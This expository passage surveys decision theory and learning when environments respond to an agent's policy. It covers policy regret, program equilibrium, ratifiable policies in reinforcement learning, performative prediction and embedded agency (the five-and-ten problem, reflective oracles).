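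Researchers later asked whether this could be improved. If the player pays a fixed cost for each change of action, the adversary needs to remember only one earlier action. For this problem, *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) proved that policy regret must grow at least like T^(2/3) when losses can be arbitrarily large. The player must switch between actions to learn which is better. Making about T^(2/3) switches adds about T^(2/3) to the regret. With far fewer switches, the player can miss a difference between the actions of about T^(−1/3) per round, which adds up to T^(2/3) over T rounds. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved the same lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for losses between 0 and 1.

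Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, then found that the rate with a fixed number of actions is (T/log T)^(2/3), up to a constant factor, so repeating one action throughout each batch is slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times within a batch, at random times, and gives more weight to losses observed close to a switch.

#### Stronger comparisons and opponents who see the policy

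Policy regret, as defined above, compares the player only with constant actions. This excludes tit-for-tat, which reacts to the other player. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) allows comparisons with strategies that react to the history and change over time. Two players who both use tit-for-tat cooperate throughout and have low regret by this measure, although their ordinary regret is high.

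Liu and colleagues proved that low regret in this sense is possible only if the comparison strategies change slowly over time and neither they nor the opponents have perfect memory. Limiting an opponent's memory to the last few rounds isn't enough, because it can store information in its own moves. For example, an opponent who defects whenever either player defected in the previous round remembers only one round, but a single defection makes it defect forever. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of past moves to fade exponentially.

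Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, considers opponents who respond to the player's policies in the current episode and the few before it. The opponent has a fixed response function R, so if the player keeps using a policy π, the opponent eventually responds with R(π, …, π). Policy regret compares the player's performance with that of the ex ante best policy, the one that does best against the response it would produce. When observations are informative enough, Arora's algorithm keeps this regret to about the square root of T. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on that rate.

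This doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) lower bound, which allows the losses to vary from round to round in any prearranged way. In Arora's setting the world and the response function stay the same, so the learner can keep one policy for longer and longer periods, and the total loss from changing policies grows only like the logarithm of T. The result also requires the response to vary smoothly with the policy. Column's reply in the commitment game doesn't, because it jumps from Right to Left when the probability of Up passes 1/2.

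### Twins

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the two players are copies of each other. They can't communicate, and they reason in the same way from the same information. Neither player's choice influences the other's, but each player's choice is strong evidence about what the copy will do.

The copy's act plays the same role as the prediction in Newcomb's problem, so causal and evidential decision theory disagree in the same way. If the player and the copy act alike with probability a, whichever act the player takes, cooperating has an evidential expected payoff of 3a and defecting has 5 − 4a. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends cooperating when a is above 5/7. Causal decision theory recommends defecting for every a, since defecting has a higher payoff whatever the copy does.

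For perfect copies that don't randomise, a is 1, so either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each. As with Newcomb's predictor, a causal decision theorist who could adopt a policy before being copied should adopt cooperation.

Cooperating for certain isn't always the best shared policy. If each copy cooperates with probability p and makes its own random draw, the expected payoff is

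3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1. But suppose that defecting against a cooperator pays 8 instead of 5. The expected payoff becomes 1 + 6p − 4p², and each copy should cooperate with probability 3/4. This earns 3.25 on average, since the copies sometimes act differently and together get 8 instead of 6.

### Programs that read each other

Two players who aren't copies of each other can still cooperate if each can read the other's decision rule. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program that takes the other programs' text as input and then chooses an act. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player can gain by submitting a different one. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea, which Tennenholtz made more formal, to a 1988 paper by Howard.

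For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz uses a program that compares the two players' program texts, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and defecting still dominates as an act.

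Submitting the program affects what the other program does, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend it to a player who expects the other to submit it too. Unlike the twins, these players choose before the acts are settled. Neither can observe the other's program before submitting their own, so the programs are independent of each other even though the acts are not.

Dominance is much less useful for choosing among programs. For any program P, the opponent might have submitted a program that cooperates if the program it faces has exactly the text of P, and defects otherwise. Against this opponent, P earns at least 3 and every other program earns at most 1. No other program or mixture of programs can therefore dominate P, even if P always cooperates, so every program is admissible, as every choice is with unrestricted response functions.

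There are also many equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that any combination of expected payoffs from independent mixed strategies can be an equilibrium outcome, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on them, which is 1 in this prisoner's dilemma. The programs carry out the agreed strategies if all the texts match, and otherwise punish the player whose text differs. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. The disadvantaged player can't gain by submitting a different program, because the punishment would leave them with at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so being able to read programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

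Comparing texts has a weakness, since an extra space is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for proofs about each other instead. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If its proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough. This is surprising because each would seem to need to prove first that the other will find a proof about it, and so on without end. The argument that they cooperate uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability.

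Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, consider programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. Each program's input is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent may have submitted. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more informative inputs increased how much cooperation players could sustain in equilibrium, and also increased cooperation in an evolutionary model in which successful programs become more common. If the input is the same whatever the opponent submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing an act, and defecting dominates again.

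## Policies that are stable and policies that are best

A buyer can check an inspection plan by asking whether some other act would earn her more, given the crates she receives now, or whether some other plan would earn her more, given the crates the supplier would then send. The two checks always give the same result if the supplier sends everyone the same crates, but a plan can pass one and fail the other if he packs each crate to suit the buyer's plan.

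To state both conditions exactly, let π(a) be the probability that policy π gives to act a, and let q(a, π) be the expected payoff of a in an environment that has responded to π. The policy then earns

V(π) = Σ π(a) q(a, π).

A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it uses has the highest q(a, π) of the available acts. An agent with such a policy can't gain from a single departure that the environment didn't foresee. A policy is *ex ante best* if no other policy has a higher V.

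If the environment does not depend on the policy, q(a, π) is a fixed number for each act. V is then a weighted average of these numbers, and it is highest exactly when all the weight falls on the acts with the highest payoff. This is also the condition for being ratifiable, so under independence the best policies are exactly the ratifiable ones.

With two acts, a and b, and a probability p of choosing a, the rate at which V changes with p is

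[q(a, p) − q(b, p)] + [p q′(a, p) + (1 − p) q′(b, p)],

where q′ is the rate at which an act's payoff changes with p. Ratifiability depends only on the first bracket, which compares the acts in the environment as it is. The second bracket measures how the environment's response changes what both acts pay.

Bell and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The opaque box's prize is 10 and the transparent box's is 5. The first bracket is then −5 and the second is 10, so raising p always raises V.

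The table adds four more of their problems. In the coordination game, the agent plays against a copy that samples its own act from the same policy. The agent gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors is also played against a copy, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −10 for a loss. In the balancing problem, the payoff of each act is reduced by 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of A, and A's payoff is 1 higher than B's.

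| Problem | Ratifiable policies and their payoffs | Ex ante best policy and its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box: 5 | Always one-box: 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Toss a fair coin: 5 | The same |
| Coordination game | Always A: 2. Always B: 1. A with probability 1/3: 2/3 | Always A: 2 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Each move with probability 1/3: −3 | Always the same move: 0 |
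| Balancing problem | Always A: −24 | A with probability 0.505: about 0.5 |

A ratifiable policy can even be the worst one available. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the agent and the copy win equally often, so the agent's expected payoff is −9 times its chance of winning. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move with equal probability, which maximizes that chance and so gives the lowest expected payoff. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would beat the copy's rock.

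Philosophers disagree about whether a rational policy has to be ratifiable. The requirement makes most sense for an agent that can't bind itself. If the predictor expects one-boxing, the agent can gain 5 by taking both boxes, so the best policy is available only to an agent that will forgo the 5 every time. Announcing the policy isn't enough, just as a player in a game can't make a visible commitment merely by announcing it.

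### What a learner settles on

Many reinforcement learning programs learn in a way that favours ratifiable policies, even though they do not represent ratifiability. To study them, Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*. It has finite sets of situations and acts, a rule for which situation comes next, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The two rules depend on the whole policy as well as on the situation and the act, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process. They also give a result for acts that the policy never takes.

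With this addition, the best policy can depend on the situation in which the agent starts, and some standard methods no longer work. The Bellman optimality equation, which lets an ordinary program find a best policy by choosing the best act in each situation, already fails in Newcomb's problem.

A *value-based* learner keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from taking each act in each situation. After each step, it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward it received plus its estimate of the reward still to come. It mostly takes acts with high estimates, but it sometimes tries others.

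Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every situation the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions, both of which apply in the limit: the learner takes only acts whose estimates are highest or arbitrarily close to the highest, and its estimates are accurate if the policy converges. Standard update rules meet the second condition when the process varies continuously with the policy, the learner tries every act infinitely often, and it adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate.

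A learner's policy can settle only if it is ratifiable. If it isn't, some act in use has a lower expected value than another act. Once the learner's estimates became accurate, it would shift towards the better act, so its policy wouldn't have settled.

In Newcomb's problem, a learner that usually one-boxes will find that two-boxing yields 5 more on average. As it two-boxes more often, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty more often, and the learner's estimates of both actions' payoffs fall. The difference between them stays at 5, so the estimates give the learner no reason to return to one-boxing.

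This result may not apply to a learner that stops exploring. If its estimates are accurate only for acts it keeps taking, the theorem guarantees only that all the acts in its final policy yield the same reward. Every policy that always takes one act, including one-boxing, meets this weaker condition. The best policy in the balancing problem fails even this condition, because it uses both acts and A always yields 1 more.

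When other drivers exploit a self-driving car, the situation has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues compare two-boxing to a driving manoeuvre that lets other drivers cut in without risk. Such a manoeuvre can perform best in a day-by-day trial, so a program that compares acts will learn to use it. The program's estimates will never separate the benefit of driving carefully from the disadvantage of being known to do so. Researchers and journalists have already reported people bullying cautious automated vehicles.

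Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to be only partly like this, since most of a car's surroundings respond to its movements, not its policy. They therefore hope to extend value-based learning with ways to detect and correct such failures. Another approach assigns values to whole policies instead of acts. Earlier work they cite found that these learners generally converge to the best policy among those they consider, but nobody yet knows how practical the approach is for large problems.

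### Learners that never settle

Every Newcomblike decision process that varies continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy. Each policy π has a corresponding set of policies that use only acts that are best in the environment's response to π. This set is convex because the response is held fixed, so a mixture of two policies in the set also uses only best acts. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it ratifiable. If the process is discontinuous, there may be no ratifiable policy.

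A learner may still be unable to reach a ratifiable policy. An *epsilon-greedy* learner takes the act with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability it tries another. Because it explores rarely, it never gives two acts equal probability, so it can't converge in Death in Damascus, where the only ratifiable policy is a fair coin toss.

A *softmax* learner can mix acts, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the act's estimated value and β is a "temperature" that falls towards zero over time. When β is small, even a slight difference between estimates can greatly affect these probabilities. Bell and colleagues tested softmax on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if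 the temperature fell slowly enough. They set the temperature after n rounds to n^(−α) and ran at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for each value of α. The success rate had a kink at α = 0.5, so they ran 510,000 trials for each of several nearby values to check that the kink was real.

Bell and colleagues proved that a slowly cooling softmax learner almost surely never converges in their Repellor Problem. In this problem, three acts form a cycle, and the reward for each is the probability of the next. When all three probabilities are above 1/4, each act also gets a bonus that grows with its own probability. The equal mixture is the only ratifiable policy. Near it, the bonus raises the reward of any act that becomes slightly more likely, so the learner chooses that act even more often.

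They suspect the same of loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, but their only evidence is from simulations. In five runs, softmax learners didn't settle. In another five, epsilon-greedy learners that explored 1 per cent of the time cycled between the three moves, and each cycle was longer than the last. Even the proportion of rounds in which they had played rock kept rising and falling.

Bell and colleagues proved two conditions on how often a learner plays each act in the long run, for problems with a single situation and learners whose policies become nearly deterministic. If the proportion of rounds spent on each act converges, all acts with a positive limiting proportion must give equal rewards, each measured when the agent always plays that act. If there are several such acts, each must also have an alternative that gives at least as much reward when the agent's policy is to always play the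 original act, since otherwise the learner could stay with the original act forever.

A learner can do better by failing to converge. The epsilon-greedy learners play one move 99 per cent of the time, so by the formula above they lose about 0.09 per round on average. They would have lost 3 per round if they had converged to the ratifiable policy.

### Predictions that change their own data

Statisticians have studied the same distinction for predictive models. A bank may predict that a customer will default and therefore charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Customers may also change their finances to get a better score. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects made accurate economic forecasts impossible. Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that some forecast will come true if the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast. Emile Grunberg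 and Franco Modigliani made the same argument that year.

In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) review the modern theory, which they founded in 2020 with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic. The theory describes a model by its parameters θ. A *distribution map* D gives the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying the model. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the expected loss of model θ on the data that results from deploying model φ.

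A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data θ induces, so θ minimises Risk(·, D(θ)). It is *performatively optimal* if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), the loss of a model on the data it induces itself. A stable model corresponds to a ratifiable policy, and an optimal model to an ex ante best policy. If D is constant, both definitions select the ordinary best model.

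For example, suppose an event has probability g = 0.2 + 0.5f when someone publishes the forecast f, and the loss is the squared error. The expected loss is

g(1 − f)² + (1 − g)f² = g(1 − g) + (f − g)².

The term g(1 − g) is the loss that remains even if the forecast f equals the true probability g, and (f − g)² is the extra loss when it does not.

| Forecast f | Resulting probability g | Loss from uncertainty, g(1 − g) | Loss from a false forecast, (f − g)² | Total |
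|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The only stable forecast is 0.4, since the event then happens with probability 0.4. But the total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1f, so the best forecast is 0, even though the event then happens a fifth of the time. Forecasting 0 makes the event rarer and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the total by more than the forecast's inaccuracy raises it.

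Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these effects by writing a model's performative risk as

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where φ is the model in use now. They call reducing the first term *learning* and reducing the second *steering*. Someone who moves from a forecast of 0.4 to 0 does badly at learning, because on the current data the loss would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. The change in the event's probability then lowers the loss by 0.20, for a net gain of 0.04.

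### When retraining settles

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. They collect data under the deployed model, fit the best model to those data and deploy that one. In the example, each new forecast equals the probability that the last one produced. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4. The loss on the data each forecast produces rises from 0.20 to 0.22, 0.23 and 0.235, even though each new forecast is the best one for the data just collected.

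The founding theorem of the field gives conditions under which retraining converges.

1. The loss is γ-strongly convex in the model's parameters, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction.
2. When a data point moves by some distance, the gradient of the loss changes by at most β times that distance.
3. When the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The measure of how far a distribution moves is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one must shift the data to turn one distribution into the other.

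If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. The proof shows that the best model for the new data moves at most εβ/γ times as far as the deployed model last moved. In the example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the bound is one half, which matches the halving of the distance to 0.4 each round.

Dropping any of the three conditions can make the result fail. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher. Then no single forecast is stable, and retraining keeps alternating between 0 and 1, as it does for a sentence about one's own credence. Similar jumps occur in practice, for instance when schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

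Convergence does little to show whether the stable model is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) cites a result that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the forecasting example, L is 1, the bound is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. The paper also describes a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible model whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

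A small change to the forecasting example has the same effect. If the event's probability is 0.1 + 0.8f, the stable forecast is 0.5 and the performative risk is 0.1 + 0.6f − 0.6f². The risk is highest at the stable forecast, where it is 0.25, compared with only 0.10 for a forecast of 0 or 1. Retraining still converges to 0.5, because each round shrinks the forecast's distance from 0.5 by a fifth.

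### Mixtures that are always stable

A forecaster who may randomise does not need outcomes to vary continuously with the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers forecasts that can influence outcomes but not the features on which the forecasts are based. He shows how to make such forecasts pass any finite list of tests for systematic error, as long as each test varies continuously with the forecast. One test might check whether forecasts near 70 per cent are too high for smokers. The forecaster first runs an online algorithm that chooses each forecast to cancel the errors of earlier ones, and then draws at random from the prediction rules the algorithm used. With n observations, the remaining error shrinks at the rate 1/√n, which is the best possible.

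Perdomo then shows that forecasts can pass such tests and still be useless. Suppose the event's probability is f + 0.01 when the forecast f is at most 0.5, and f − 0.01 when it is higher. No single forecast matches the probability it produces, but a forecaster who randomises equally between 0.5 and a number just above it will pass every continuous test almost perfectly. These forecasts don't help anyone tell when the event will happen, and their loss of about 0.25 is the highest possible. Forecasting 0 or 1 every time would have a loss of 0.01.

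In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) extended the positive result to models that influence features as well as outcomes. They proved that any deterministic online algorithm with vanishing regret leads to stability, whatever the distribution map. If the algorithm deploys T models in turn, the mixture that picks one of them at random is stable up to an error that, on average over the data drawn, is at most the algorithm's regret divided by T.

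In the proof, the algorithm deploys a model in each round, receives the data that model induces, and incurs a loss on those data. Vanishing regret means that its average loss is almost as low as that of the best single model on the same data, even if the data depend on what the algorithm did. This is the definition of a stable mixture, apart from sampling noise, which averages out. For convex losses, ordinary gradient descent achieves an error of about 1/√T after T rounds.

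In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, the learner can instead forecast the average of all past outcomes. If it starts at 1/2, its forecasts are 1/2, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. They approach 1/2, and the average loss approaches 1/4, which happens to be the lowest any forecast can achieve.

The theorem also covers several learners that influence the same data, and data that depend on every model deployed so far. But there may be no single model that is stable. Even when the map is continuous, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game if ε is greater than γ/β.

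The theorem also does not guarantee a low performative risk. It concerns ordinary regret, not policy regret, so it ignores the data that other models would have produced. For example, when a forecast f makes the event's probability 0.1 + 0.8f, a learner that forecasts the average of past outcomes converges to 0.5, the forecast with the highest performative risk.

A stable mixture may also contain false forecasts. In the same example, suppose the forecaster announces 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The event has a probability of 0.1 when the forecast is 0 and 0.9 when it is 1, and the loss is 0.10. Using the same forecast every time could do no better than 0.25 on these data, so the mixture is stable. Yet each announcement is wrong by 10 percentage points, and 0.1 would have been better whenever the forecaster announced 0.

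### Which to aim for

The main practical argument for stability is that a company can check it. The company can collect data from the model it has deployed, fit the best model to those data and see whether the new model does better. To check that a model is optimal, the company must know how every alternative would perform after people had responded to it. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider optimality usually more desirable than stability, because it means the lowest possible loss, but also much harder to achieve. Gradual improvement is guaranteed to find an optimal model only if the performative risk is convex.

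This difference grows when several firms affect each other's data. In *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) point out that a firm setting prices rarely knows how demand depends on its own and its rivals' prices. If it assumes the wrong relationship, the policy it calculates as optimal may be bad. But the firms can check stability from the demand they observe. To make retraining converge, Zhong and colleagues estimate how strongly the firms' decisions shift the data and adjust the loss functions accordingly. In simulations that included oil and ride-share markets, their method converged faster and with lower losses than five alternatives.

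Stability is easy to check, but this is less of an advantage than it seems, because the check uses only data that the model itself has influenced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. A company whose stable model performs badly could find this out by trying a very different model, but its own data give it no reason to try one.

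The objection to optimality is that it rewards steering people. *Performative Power* (2022) studies how far a firm can change a population through its predictions. A firm with little of this power can lower its loss only by learning about people as they are, while a firm with a lot of it can also lower its loss by changing them. For example, a video service could improve its predictions by making its viewers' tastes more uniform, and an optimal model would do this if doing so lowered the loss.

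A forecaster who aims for stability doesn't choose a model for its influence, but the model still influences people. In the first forecasting example, the stable forecast of 0.4 is accurate, but it makes the event twice as likely as a forecast of 0 would. If the event is a bank run, the accurate forecast does more damage than the false forecast of 0.

Whether steering is objectionable also depends on what the loss measures. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples. When a hospital predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that prevents it. When a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. Squared error penalises the first prediction and rewards the second. A hospital that optimised accuracy alone would therefore have an incentive to favour predictions that cause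 deaths over predictions that prevent readmissions.

A loss that counts readmissions and deaths would remove this incentive, and steering would then be the model's purpose. Schools that predict which students may drop out already want their predictions to change the result. Fybish and Susnjak report Khosrowi's worry that this approach may lead people to stop trusting models whose makers let their values shape the predictions. Khosrowi also rejects the opposite policy of cancelling out every effect of a prediction, since some effects are good.

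The people who respond to a model may benefit too. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, distinguishes gaming from improvement. An applicant who changes schools only to get a higher class rank is gaming, while one who studies more raises their rank by becoming a better student. A college that treats its applicants' behaviour as fixed can't account for this difference when it chooses an admissions rule. To encourage studying, it has to consider how applicants would respond to rules it has never used.

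## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

In every problem so far, we could list the available policies and ask what each would earn. A buyer may not know how the supplier would pack a crate under a different inspection plan, but the question still makes sense because we look at the problem from outside and can imagine putting one buyer after another into the same market.

An *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about, like a program that can read its own source code and a description of the computer running it. Its policy is a fact about that world. If the source code determines what the program will do, then the same world with a different policy is a contradiction, and only one row of the program's payoff table is possible.

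### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show that this can defeat an agent even when there are no predictors, opponents or copies. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It is a program that knows its own source code and the code of its small world, which pays 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. Before acting, it spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

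"If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it never to find such a proof, but if it searches for long enough, it always does.

In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0."

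1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find a proof that favours the $5, so it will take the $5.
2. It then gets 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P".
4. According to Löb's theorem, whenever a suitable proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P. So P has a proof.
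5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. Both "if I take the $10, I get 0" and "if I take the $10, I get 10" are true of an agent that takes the $5. The agent's mistake is to treat the first as information about what would happen if it took the $10. To learn that, it needs a counterfactual, but the "if" part would contradict its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover logical impossibilities.

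In this design, a proof can only lead the agent to take the $5. A different agent could look for any proof of what the two acts pay, starting with the shortest, and take the act with the higher payoff in the first proof it finds. In this simple world it would take the $10, because the correct payoffs are easy to prove. But if we replaced the world's program with a more complicated one that always gives the same results, the correct proof would get longer while the misleading one hardly would, so the agent might find the misleading one first.

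### Uncertainty and exploration

Real agents are never quite certain what they will do. Jeffrey's formula requires some uncertainty, because the probability of an outcome given an act of probability zero is 0/0. But uncertainty alone doesn't make the conditional probabilities sensible.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the right path is worth 10, the left path is worth 5, and the damage lowers the agent's payoff by 100. Because the agent expects to go right only if it is damaged, its expected payoff given that it goes right is −90, so it goes left even though an undamaged agent would get more by going right.

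The agent could instead force itself to try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would then learn what the right path is worth, but only as an isolated, unpredictable departure from its policy. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. The agent might gain from a rare random theft, because the interviewer can't foresee it, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent whose policy was to steal. Exploration therefore helps an agent find a ratifiable policy, which may not be the best one ex ante.

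### Models that keep the agent outside

Most theories avoid these problems by separating the agent from its environment. Hutter's AIXI interacts with its environment only by sending actions and receiving observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and doesn't have to think about his own mind. AIXI is also more powerful than any world it considers, since those worlds are computable and AIXI is not.

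Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this separation dualism and consider it accurate for programs that play chess or Go. In their alternative, a hidden state s can influence both the agent's acts and its observations. The agent's model μ therefore assigns probabilities to its own acts a₁, a₂, … as well as to its observations e₁, e₂, …:

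μ(s, a₁, e₁, a₂, …) = μ(s) μ(a₁ | s) μ(e₁ | s, a₁) μ(a₂ | s, a₁, e₁) ….

When an agent is part of the world it reasons about, its acts both influence the world and provide evidence about it. For example, looking at cat pictures may be a way to procrastinate and also a sign that the air in the room is bad.

Causal decision theory gives the correct answer about the two paths. If the chance of damage is 0.001 whichever way the agent goes, the right path is worth 9.9 and the left path 4.9. But the calculation assumes a causal diagram in which the act is a separate node that can change while everything else stays fixed. Whoever drew the diagram has already separated the agent from the world, which the agent in the five-and-ten problem could not do.

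When an agent makes several choices in a row, evidential decision theory has two natural extensions. The agent can treat only its next act as evidence, or it can treat its whole plan as evidence. Suppose a predictor fills a box today if it expects a person to pay $1,000 tomorrow. Opening the box gives her no evidence about whether she will pay, but her plan to pay is evidence that the box is full. If she treats her whole plan as evidence, she should therefore plan to pay. Once she has seen inside the box, paying is no longer evidence about its contents, so she has no reason to go through with it. Causal decision theory has only one natural extension, since under it neither an act nor a plan counts as evidence about the hidden state.

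As with Jeffrey's formula, the model must give every act a positive probability. But the agents Everitt and colleagues study have deterministic policies, so the model is wrong about the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues accept this error and assume the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent.

*Updateless decision theory* goes further and recommends the policy that would have looked best before the agent observed anything. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a game in which Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever it is. Showing only low cards costs her 50 cents on average, while never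 showing a card costs 25 cents, so before the game she should choose never to show her card.

This approach requires the agent, before it observes anything, to foresee every situation it might end up in. An agent much smaller than its world can't do that.

### Hypothesis lists that omit the truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, and most guarantees about what it will learn assume that the list includes the truth and gives it positive probability. Machine learning researchers call this assumption *realizability*, and game theorists say that the prior has a *grain of truth*. A buyer who left out the hypothesis that a crate contains washers could add it, but an embedded agent can't add a complete description of its world, because that description would have to include the agent in full detail along with everything else.

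Some guarantees hold even without a grain of truth. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, a Bayesian that starts with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses never falls more than about 10 bits behind the best of them, however many predictions it makes. But its beliefs may never settle. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the learner's only hypotheses are that heads has a probability of 1/4 or 3/4, and it starts out thinking these equally likely. The odds in favour of 3/4 are then 3 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. This difference keeps swinging between large positive and large negative values, so the learner repeatedly becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis and then of the other.

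When the world contains other agents of the same kind, having a grain of truth may even be inconsistent. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) begins with a consistent example. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or forever, but will defect permanently after any defection. The best reply to these beliefs is a policy of the same form, so each agent's actual policy is among those the other considers possible. If both agents also consider tit-for-tat possible, the best reply is no longer among the policies they consider.

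Adding the missing best reply to an agent's list doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that a longer list changes the agent's beliefs, which may change its own best reply, and the other agent's list may not include that new reply. A workable list must already contain the best replies of agents who use that list.

### Reflective oracles

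Leike and colleagues construct such a list using an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can query the oracle about whether a program T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and T can query the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of 1 is above p and no if the probability of 0 is above 1 − p. In the remaining cases, such as when the probability of 1 is exactly p, it may answer at random.

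The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

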